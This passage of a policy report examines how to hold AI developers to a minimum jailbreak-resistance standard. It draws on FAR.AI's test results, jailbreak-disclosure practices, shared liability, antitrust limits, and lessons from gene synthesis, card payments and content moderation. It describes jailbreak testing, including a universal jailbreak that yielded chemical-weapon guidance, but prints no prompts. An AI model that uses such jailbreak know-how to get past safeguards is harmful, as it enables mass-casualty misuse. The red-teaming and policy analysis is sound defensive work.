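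The accord may yet lead to something stronger. Jay Clayton, who heads the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have had such an organisation for decades. It writes rules, inspects firms, publishes its disciplinary decisions and can expel a firm from the business. It has this power because federal law requires most brokers to belong and a government agency supervises it. Clayton used to run that agency, so he will know how this differs from a voluntary group that members can leave. His task force should report around the start of February 2027, based on the 120-day deadline in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

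### A candidate test

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its July ranking. Under version 1.0, no known or easily found variant of the listed jailbreaks should reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues reason that the right level of protection is hard to define, but a minimum is much easier. A developer can meet this one with defences that others already use and have described publicly, such as separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

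The standard is achievable. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed in July, as did their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. According to Timm and colleagues, failing shows that a model lacks state-of-the-art protection, but a model that passes may still be insecure because the test leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

Finding no working jailbreak in a sample also doesn't show that none exist. The techniques in the standard can combine into more than 100 million different jailbreaks. FAR.AI's random search could not rule out a success rate of 3 in 1,000, which would mean about 300,000 working ones. The expert's 500 attempts make such a large number less likely.

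The wording would also need to be more precise before anyone could enforce it. "Reliably" and "readily discoverable" are open to dispute, and FAR.AI counts only jailbreaks that work on at least 75% of the requests in a field, so one that worked on 70% would not count. Developers might also train against the test. FAR.AI adapted its attacks because companies tend to block the exact prompts that circulate online, and a company could likewise block a fixed list of test prompts. A fair arrangement might publish the types of attack and the pass mark in advance but keep the prompts secret until each round of testing ended.

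FAR.AI may not be the right body to decide who passes. It tests models before release for many developers, so it has working relationships with some of the companies it would judge. A panel of several testers would reduce this conflict of interest.

The standard also doesn't fit open-weight models well. The version on the developer's own service might pass, but an altered copy would fail immediately. A minimum for developers of these models would have to limit how dangerous a model can be if its weights are to be published.

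### When outsiders find a jailbreak

People keep inventing jailbreaks, so a model that met the minimum in July may fall short in October. Outside researchers find many of these jailbreaks, so the minimum would last longer if every developer accepted their reports and fixed the problems. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compares how the companies handle such reports. Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so both have a stake in the matter.

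OpenAI and Anthropic pay selected researchers for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must first sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company grades their reports against criteria they can't see. Through a separate channel, Anthropic also accepts reports of hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 from anyone, with no confidentiality agreement and no payment.

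Google, Meta and xAI do not accept reports of jailbreaks through their programmes for reporting other security flaws. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which offer no way to describe a method. xAI gives an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

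Secrecy makes a weakness more likely to go unfixed at other companies. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on three developers' models and reports it to the first may not be free to tell the other two. If the first belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, it can pass the warning to other members, but xAI is not a member. Companies may also avoid recording a problem because a victim could later use the record against them in court.

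Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade reports on a common scale, warn every affected developer at once, and let researchers publish after a fixed period. The cybersecurity industry has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to that centre, although developers can still ignore the reports. Anthropic has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of hacking jailbreaks.

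### Penalties that don't lower the minimum

Anyone with an account can test a hosted model, so among a dozen developers a lapse is fairly easy to notice. The textbook way to sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is to answer defection with defection. In the earlier example with competition for customers, a player that dropped from effort 7 to effort 1 gained 30 cents. If the others then dropped to 1 for good, the first player would lose 60 cents in every later round, so dropping would lose money on average as long as the chance of each further round was above one in three.

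That threat may work, but carrying it out would badly harm the public, because every developer's filters would then be weak. A penalty that falls only on the defector avoids this. In the example, a player earns an extra 5 cents for each unit of effort it drops, so a penalty of more than 5 cents a unit would remove the temptation, and the other players could stay at 7.

Large customers could impose such a penalty by requiring in their contracts that developers pass a safety test. Some would, but customers whose work the filters keep interrupting would prefer looser ones. Governments are bigger buyers with a clearer interest in safety. OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework includes a "procurement gate", presumably a rule that agencies buy only from developers that meet its requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that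 this gate, like the proposed audits, depends on prerequisites that the proposal does not spell out. Agencies could not apply such a rule until there was a test for developers to pass.

Cloud companies are in a good position to help because they sell several developers' models. Amazon and Microsoft, which both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, could require a model to pass a test before they list it. Insurers could charge lax developers more, though they would struggle to price a kind of disaster that has never happened.

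If a body such as the Forum punished a lax developer by cutting it off from shared threat data, the developer would learn of new jailbreaks later and its model would stay easier to misuse. It makes more sense to warn every developer about jailbreaks, member or not, and to penalize lax ones by withholding other benefits, such as a place in the common credential scheme.

### Sharing the bill for a disaster

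*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a stronger incentive. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, each paying a share that depended on its own riskiness. American insurance companies already have a similar arrangement, in which state guarantee funds collect money from the surviving companies when one fails.

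Suppose that a lax developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that does $300 billion of damage, and that it could pay $50 billion before going bankrupt. Its own expected loss is $50 million a year, so it has no financial reason to buy filters for $100 million a year, even if they would eliminate the danger. Under Friedman's scheme, its rivals would face an expected loss of $250 million a year. A rival bearing 30% of that would have $75 million a year at stake, which is a strong reason to press for the filters or even help pay for them. In terms of the minimum-effort game, the scheme raises what each developer gains from a higher minimum.

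Friedman expects the companies to respond by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, and perhaps by insuring one another. Large American law firms, which compete fiercely, already do this. The insurance could have tiers, with basic cover open only to developers that meet a minimum standard.

The obvious objection is that a developer might take more risks if others will pay for the consequences. Friedman would make the others pay only after the responsible company had exhausted its own resources. He adds that the public already bears any losses beyond that, whereas rivals who had to bear them could do something about them. He is less sure about letting a company go bankrupt first, because a careless buyer might acquire its technology.

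Measuring risk is harder. Friedman suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure how big a developer is. A large, careful company would pay more than a small, careless one, and neither would pay less for improving its filters. Results from a test like FAR.AI's would be a better basis.

The scheme also needs courts to find somebody liable, as Friedman acknowledges. That is difficult in misuse cases, because a developer can argue that the attacker would have got the same help from another model. And an American scheme may not reach a Chinese or French company that publishes its weights. If such a company were outside the pool, the members would have no claim on it and could not make it improve.

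### What competition law allows

Because AI developers compete with one another, American antitrust law applies to their agreements on safeguards. It treats some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever their effects. Courts judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably survive this test, but suggests that Congress write an explicit exemption to remove the doubt.

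Antitrust law gives good reason to doubt that developers can hold one another to minimum safeguards by agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. If developers agreed to delay releases or raise prices, a court would probably also reject the risk of misuse as a defense.

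A common test carries less legal risk, especially if independent experts write it, any developer can take it, and each company decides for itself what to do with the results. Sharing information about attacks is also fairly safe legally. In 2014, the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

The danger is greater if incumbents write the standard to suit themselves. In another Supreme Court case, from 1988, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring lost after packing a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic pipe out of the code. Publishers of open weights could make a similar complaint about a standard that only hosted models can pass. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission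 (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, has warned that companies may use safety fears to win rules that shut out competitors.

The FTC could also help enforce a minimum. It is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that publicly promised to meet a standard and then secretly fell short might be deceiving its customers, so even a voluntary promise could have legal consequences if it were specific enough to break.

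### Did the developers that scored badly improve?

Nobody has shown that xAI or Google strengthened its safeguards because of FAR.AI's ranking. Grok 4.5 resisted biological jailbreaks better than Grok 4.3, but xAI had made that improvement before the results came out. xAI's rise from last to third in F5 Labs' index between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 is a better sign that the ranking had an effect, though that index uses a different test. Google disputed FAR.AI's findings. It later released Gemini 4 Argon to vetted security professionals first, as its rivals had already done with their strongest models.

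Two Chinese developers changed their practices after criticism. Moonshot cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training after government testers exposed K3's weak safeguards, and DeepSeek published its risk policy a year after Transformer complained about V3.2. Beijing's proposed export controls may have influenced the developers as much as the criticism did.

Anthropic, whose safeguards were already among the strongest, responded most clearly to pressure. Within days of Fable 5's launch in June, the US government cut off access to the model over an alleged hacking jailbreak. Anthropic soon opened its public channel for reporting such jailbreaks, but it still requires confidentiality from people who report biological jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this difference reflects the strength of outside pressure more than the severity of the risk.

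## What do gene synthesis, card payments and content moderation show?

DNA makers, payment companies and social networks also screen for misuse while competitors can undercut them by doing less. All three industries have tried to bring the companies that do less up to a common standard, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Gene synthesis: a voluntary club

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. Customers submit a genetic sequence online and receive the DNA by post. Most want it for research on medicines, crops or basic biology, but some could order part of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

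Three years later, five manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a Harmonized Screening Protocol. According to the founders' statement, ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, members screen customers and compare the complete sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens. If a sequence raises concern, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it, according to *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* by Gammack, who runs a DNA company that follows this practice.

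According to GEN, a biotechnology news site, the consortium's five founders claimed in 2009 to make 80% of all synthesised genes. The consortium had 23 members by 2022, but AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) credits it with only the majority of the world's capacity. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but they give no sign that the consortium's share has grown. Its share of companies is certainly much smaller. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. They think many of the others, especially in poorer countries, don't screen because no government has asked them to, not because they object.

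Screening costs companies money and delays some orders. Checking a sequence is cheap, because free software can do it, but checking a customer used to take a person, who might have to look through publications, employers and sanctions lists. The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) cites a study that put the cost of a customer check at $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. Gammack warns that a provider that skips screening may win the sale. Beal and Alexanian's *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2025) treats this as a collective action problem, in which less careful companies beat the others on price and speed.

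A DNA synthesis company that skips screening, much like a lax AI developer, has little to fear from the consequences. IFP notes that there is no known case of anyone building a bioweapon from synthetic DNA. If someone did, investigators would struggle to trace the DNA to the company that made it unless that company had kept good records.

### What a test of the DNA makers found

A company must show that it can screen before it joins the consortium, but the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) found that members don't have to be retested. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system".

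Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested how well gene synthesis screening works. Of 38 providers, 36 shipped material they should have stopped. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 consortium members in the sample, according to the American Council on Science and Health. Only one company noticed a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

IFP says a 2025 study with similar findings drew heated debate over its method, but that several unpublished studies, with industry and government involvement, confirmed that screening is inadequate. The members' results matter more here than the outsiders', because if most members fail, getting everyone else to join would achieve little until somebody also checked the screening. The Frontier Model Forum has the same gap, since it too sets no minimum that members must keep meeting.

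### What the US government did

The United States first promoted screening through its research funding. A framework published in April 2024 required scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from providers that screened orders. In May 2025 a presidential order required officials to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the health department's ASPR. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

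Under the new policy, the same scientists may buy only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order above a short minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers itself, replacing the honour system that Gammack complained about. The rules extend to benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in a laboratory. New machines must block any job that verified software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use.

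A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a reason to supervise their staff. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover people who take no federal money. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers still have little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) quotes experts with other doubts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the benchtop machines already in use, which the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back but does not cover. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but is unsure whether NIST will get the money for its new work.

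Congress could close the largest gap, but it had not done so by mid-November. The bipartisan *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. Its sponsors say it will require providers to screen both orders and customers (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework*, 2026). The House has a similar bill. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking for mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). AI companies have an interest in this safeguard because DNA makers would pay for it.

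American rules can also reach companies abroad. IFP's researchers spoke to a German provider that had adopted better screening to avoid losing customers who wanted to qualify for US federal grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to spread screening this way without a treaty. One provider is thin evidence, but its case shows how the rule could work.

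### Does one unguarded supplier undo the rest?

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that one underregulated gene synthesis supplier can defeat screening for everyone. About 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, so it recommends putting screening on the agenda of the US–China AI talks. Screening would place little burden on AI developers and would be easier to verify than most other promises.

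IFP disagrees with the weakest-link view. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars carried one. In IFP's model of attackers who order DNA, however, screening by a few providers achieved almost nothing, though its value rose quickly once 50% to 60% of providers screened. IFP's goal is for more than 80% of providers to screen by 2030, and for 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

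Screening works better when attackers don't know which providers screen. If 80% of providers screen, each with a 90% chance of catching a dangerous order, an attacker who picks a provider at random has a 72% chance of getting caught on the first order (0.8 × 0.9). If the attacker knows which providers don't screen, the chance is zero. IFP therefore opposes public lists of the providers that screen. The new US policy reduces this uncertainty somewhat, because scientists have to know which suppliers are certified.

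Uncertainty about which provider has the weakest safeguards would protect AI models much less than DNA synthesis. Sending a test order to a DNA company costs money, takes time and leaves a delivery address. An attacker can try a jailbreak on a hosted model in seconds, and can test a downloaded one without anyone knowing. Published rankings such as FAR.AI's may push lax developers to improve, but they also help attackers find the weakest models, which attackers could still do by testing if nobody published rankings.

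Screening may also become less effective. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, a funder that helped produce IFP's plan. They welcome the US policy, but warn that new laboratory techniques and AI agents have made many current screening methods inadequate unless they are improved. They are starting a second programme to secure other suppliers, including contract and automated laboratories, and say they would give synthesis screening less priority if it stopped working well enough.

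### Card payments: fining the bank

Card companies had more power over their laggards. When a shop takes a card payment, its bank sends the payment through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the customer's bank. To accept cards, a shop needs a bank that belongs to the network, and that bank has to follow the network's rules.

In 2004 the big card companies combined their security requirements into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Under it, any business that handles card numbers must, for example, encrypt them when they travel over public networks and limit which employees can see them. An assessor checks the largest merchants every year, while most small shops fill in a questionnaire.

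Card networks usually fine the shop's bank, which recovers the money from the shop under their contract. After hackers stole card data from the American shoe and clothing retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's two banks about $13 million. The banks collected it from Genesco, which denied breaking the rules and sued Visa. The risk of being fined for a shop's carelessness gives its bank a reason to supervise it.

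At first many merchants did little to meet the standard. In December 2006 Visa offered $20 million in rewards to American banks whose merchants complied, and threatened fines of $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed a deadline in 2007. By Visa's count, the share of its largest American merchants that had proved their compliance rose from about 12% in 2006 to about 77% at the end of 2007. Several large thefts of card data, among other pressures, were also pushing merchants to improve, so the fines may not explain the whole increase.

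Passing the card industry's security assessment did not make a company secure. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed payments for many shops, had passed before it discovered that hackers had stolen data on more than 100 million cards. An AI developer could likewise pass a minimum test and still have weak safeguards, as FAR.AI's researchers acknowledge about their own test.

Banks also share a list of merchants they have dropped, which Mastercard runs and calls MATCH. A bank that ends a merchant's contract for certain reasons, such as fraud or money laundering, has to add the merchant to the list, and other banks check it before accepting a new merchant. An entry normally lasts five years. Most banks will refuse a listed merchant, though the listing doesn't formally bar it. A merchant listed by mistake usually depends on its former bank to correct the entry.

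*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes applying both ideas to AI tools that design proteins. Universities and companies would vouch for their researchers, as a bank answers for its merchants, and an institution that kept vouching for people who misused the tools could lose access for all its researchers. Tool providers would also share lists of people they had removed. This system would suit specialised tools better than general chatbots, because most chatbot users have no institution to vouch for them.

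Card networks can also stop sales for reasons unrelated to card security. In 2011 the computer scientists Kirill Levchenko, Stefan Savage and colleagues studied goods advertised in junk email and made test purchases to see which banks took the money. Three banks handled the payments for 95% of the advertised medicines, counterfeit goods and software in the study. Sellers could replace a website in hours, but getting a new merchant account took longer and cost more. Brand owners later made test purchases and reported the accounts to the card networks. Follow-up research led by Damon McCoy found that these reports seriously disrupted several sellers.

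Criminals can get around the card networks. Ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's files and demand payment, ask for cryptocurrency, so card companies cannot stop them. But a shop that sells to ordinary people cannot easily do without cards.

### Listing lax countries

Countries can be laggards too. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the leading industrial countries founded in 1989, writes the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It cannot fine countries, but it assesses their laws and how they apply them, and publishes two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix weaknesses under closer monitoring. FATF asks its members to take special precautions, and sometimes countermeasures, against countries on the "black list", which are the worst cases.

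The lists work mainly through banks, which treat a listed country as a riskier place to do business. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries brought their laws against terrorist financing up to FATF's standard faster than unlisted ones, especially if they depended more on foreign banks. Pakistan, for instance, spent four years on the grey list and completed 34 required steps before FATF removed it in 2022.

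Better laws did not always mean better enforcement. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of assessed countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012, but nearly all of them scored poorly on how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering in practice. A country can pass a law to escape a list much faster than it can train investigators or change its banks. Likewise, an AI developer could publish a good risk policy long before its safeguards improved.

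The pressure also harmed people who had done nothing wrong. Banks that risked large fines for a mistake and earned little from a poor country or a risky trade often dropped all such customers, a practice called de-risking. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many firms that send money abroad, including Dahabshiil, which carried a large share of the money that Somalis in Britain sent home. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about three-quarters of large international banks said they had cut back the accounts they held for foreign banks. FATF has repeatedly said that banks should judge customers case by case, but a bank that loses little by refusing a customer has no strong reason to follow that advice.

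AI developers could make the same choice. If a developer faced heavy penalties whenever a verified user did harm, its safest response would be to refuse small security firms, independent researchers and whole countries. Rules that punish developers for harmful approvals would also need some penalty for wrongful refusals.

### Content moderation: recognising what others have seen

Social networks and file-hosting services deal with material that spreads by copying. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns a photograph into a digital fingerprint, or hash, that stays nearly the same if someone resizes the picture or changes its colours slightly. Organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation keep fingerprints of known sexual abuse images, and a service can compare every upload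 with them without holding the images itself.

American law makes online services report child sexual abuse material they find, but has not required them to search for it. In 2023 Facebook made about 17.8 million reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, while Apple made 267. Some of the gap reflects the difference between a social network and a company that mainly stores private files. But Apple also dropped a 2021 plan to check photos being uploaded to its cloud storage, after privacy advocates objected that governments could force the company to look for other things. A service that doesn't look for abuse can appear clean and avoid the bad publicity of finding it.

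Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist material in 2016 and founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism the next year. When one member removes a video, it can add the fingerprint to the database, and each of the others decides under its own rules whether to remove copies. After a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, including 1.2 million that it blocked during upload. Some of the rest got through because users had edited the video, and the companies shared fingerprints of more than 800 visibly different versions.

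Law enforcement and payment companies have pushed some of the services that stayed out to change their practices. Telegram, a messaging app, refused for years to work with the Internet Watch Foundation. It joined in December 2024, about four months after French police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom investigated small file-sharing services under the Online Safety Act. In 2025 it reported that two had started matching fingerprints, while several others had blocked British visitors instead, which did not benefit visitors elsewhere.

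In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the pornography site Pornhub after a newspaper column described abuse videos there. Within days the site took down every video from unverified uploaders, which was most of its collection. Years of criticism had achieved less. The card companies had no expertise in moderating videos, but the site depended on them for income.

### Where banned users went

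Researchers have followed displacement more closely on social networks than in gene synthesis or card payments, because they can watch the same groups move. Maura Conway and colleagues found that Twitter's removals had broken up the Islamic State's networks there by 2017. Supporters had moved much of their activity to Telegram. When Telegram and the European police agency Europol removed many of their channels in November 2019, supporters tried smaller apps, some of which also removed them.

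Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit, a large discussion site, acted against them. One supported Donald Trump, and the other consisted of men resentful about their lack of relationships with women. Both communities became less active and attracted fewer newcomers. In the Trump community, however, the posts of people who moved became more hostile, so Reddit's action may have left a smaller but more extreme group.

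This resembles the invented example of 100 refused attackers, in which the most determined people were the ones who carried on. But part of the loss in these cases came from moving to platforms with smaller audiences. A propagandist needs an audience, whereas a hacker loses nothing by switching to a less popular AI model if it can do the job. Displacement should therefore set AI attackers back less than it did these communities, and the social media studies are probably too optimistic as a guide to AI misuse.

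The evidence is thinner for card payments and gene synthesis. The junk email research shows that sellers found it hard to replace their banks, and the DNA study shows that suppliers without safeguards were easy to find. Neither study tracked refused customers to their next supplier.

### How AI models compare

The table puts the three fields beside hosted and open-weight models.

| | Is there a chokepoint? | Can outsiders see a violation? | Does the laggard pay? | Can people copy the good once it is out? |
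|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene synthesis | Partly: IFP counts about 200 makers of gene-length DNA, most of them in a few countries | Only with test orders | Rarely so far; the US rules will cost it federally funded customers | Yes, with laboratory skills |
| Card payments | Yes: a few networks | Partly, through assessments, complaints and thefts | Yes: fines, or loss of its account | No: every payment needs the network |
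| Content moderation | Not usually, though some sites need card payments | On public pages, but rarely in private messages | Sometimes, when regulators, police or card companies act | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Hosted AI models | Partly: developers control their own models, and many rely on cloud companies | Yes: anyone with an account can test refusals | Rarely | No, unless someone steals the weights |
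| Open-weight AI models | Hardly any after release | Weak safeguards are easy to test, but private use is invisible | Rarely | Yes, for anyone with the storage |

Hosted models most resemble card payments, because the company running the model can refuse any request. But the developers have no equivalent of Visa, which can fine careless members under its contracts. Cloud companies could perhaps fill that role for developers that rent their computers.

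The AI industry is organised more like gene synthesis. In both, a group of the more careful companies has written down good practice, members bear a cost that others avoid, and customers can buy elsewhere. DNA makers spent 17 years with a voluntary protocol before the US government backed it with verified tests and penalties, and most of the members in Edison, Toner and Esvelt's sample still let dangerous orders through. Testing an AI model is easier than testing a DNA company, so AI developers have less excuse for leaving poor safeguards undetected that long.

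Open-weight models are most like the images and videos that platforms moderate, because nobody can recall the copies. Fingerprints work for abuse images because possessing or sharing one is itself harmful, so finding a copy is enough to act on. But a hospital and a blackmailer may hold identical copies of a model's weights, so finding a copy doesn't show whether anyone is misusing it.

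## Which developers does the law not reach?

A law can force a lax developer to improve, unlike the industry's voluntary agreements, but only if it covers that developer and its requirements are strict enough. As of December 2026, the main American state laws on frontier models mostly require disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to reduce the risk of misuse but doesn't specify by how much. These laws also use size thresholds that leave out some developers of very capable models.

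### What the laws demand

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add smaller models based on their abilities and reach. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

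A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet the duties. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. If a model exceeds those levels, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. The developer sets the levels itself, as it would in a company policy, but has to justify them to the Commission's AI Office.

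OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese frontier developer. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make them strengthen a model's safeguards or withdraw the model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. But the Code doesn't define the "appropriate access" that developers should give outside testers.

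California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not make false statements about catastrophic risk. But the law sets no standard for the safeguards themselves, so a developer with weak safeguards could comply by describing them accurately and maintaining them as described.

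New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and that ban could have served as a minimum standard. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the law close to California's.

| Law | Size threshold | What it requires on misuse | Largest fine |
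|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission | Assess and reduce the risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; full duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Almost the same as California's | Almost the same, with incident reports due in 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

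For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million. California's largest fine, $1 million, is less than an hour of that company's revenue, so publicity is probably the stronger deterrent there.

California State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed another approach in SB 813 in 2025. As introduced, the bill would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for harm. Certification would have been voluntary, so a lax developer could have ignored it. Congress could also override state laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), a bipartisan draft from June would create a federal framework and temporarily block some state AI laws.

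China has regulated generative AI since 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering it to the Chinese public. The rules mainly target content that the government considers harmful or politically sensitive, and they do not cover services offered only to foreigners.

### Six kinds of developer

The table applies the European and American laws to six kinds of developer.

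| Developer | EU AI Act | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Large American company with hosted models, such as Anthropic | Applies | Apply |
| Large Chinese company with hosted models, such as Alibaba | Applies if it offers a model above the threshold in Europe | Probably do not apply yet |
| Foreign company that publishes weights, such as Moonshot | Applies above the threshold, but a recall cannot reach copies | Probably do not apply yet |
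| Laboratory below the thresholds | Basic documentation only, unless the Commission adds its model | Do not apply |
| Person who retrains a published model | Applies only after very heavy retraining | Full duties do not apply without $500 million in revenue |
| State laboratory | Does not apply to purely military or national security uses | Full duties are unlikely to apply |

The Chinese companies use too little computation for the American state laws to cover them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, by Epoch AI's estimates, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached those laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, enough to meet the European threshold. By the same estimates, Kimi K2.5 is below both thresholds, although it nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

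These thresholds therefore identify the developers that spend the most on training, who don't always have the most dangerous models. A company that copies a stronger model's abilities through distillation can stay below the thresholds while catching up. The Commission's power to add a smaller model is a sensible remedy, but officials first have to find out that the model is dangerous, and by then its weights may be public.

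In California, a company that passes the computing threshold with less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents, but it needs no framework. A young company that has raised billions from investors and sold little could fall into this group, and its low revenue would not limit the harm if it released a dangerous model.

The EU exempts developers who publish their weights from some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission could order Moonshot to withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. But it might struggle to collect the fine from a company with little business in Europe, and thousands of people might already have downloaded the weights. The EU can more easily enforce its rules against Mistral, which is based in France.

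The largest gap is in how the law treats people who retrain published models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, far more than it takes to remove a model's refusals. Almost none of the thousands of people who have put altered models on Hugging Face would come near that. California's law counts later retraining towards a model's total computation, so someone who altered a very large model might technically be covered, but a hobbyist would not owe the full duties.

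State laboratories mostly answer to their own governments. Criminals can't misuse a model that a laboratory keeps secret unless someone steals it, but some state laboratories publish their models. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released the Falcon models, whose original versions did well in Tech Against Terrorism's tests. If a state published a more dangerous model, California regulators could do little about it, and EU regulators probably not much more.

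### How governments responded to Grok

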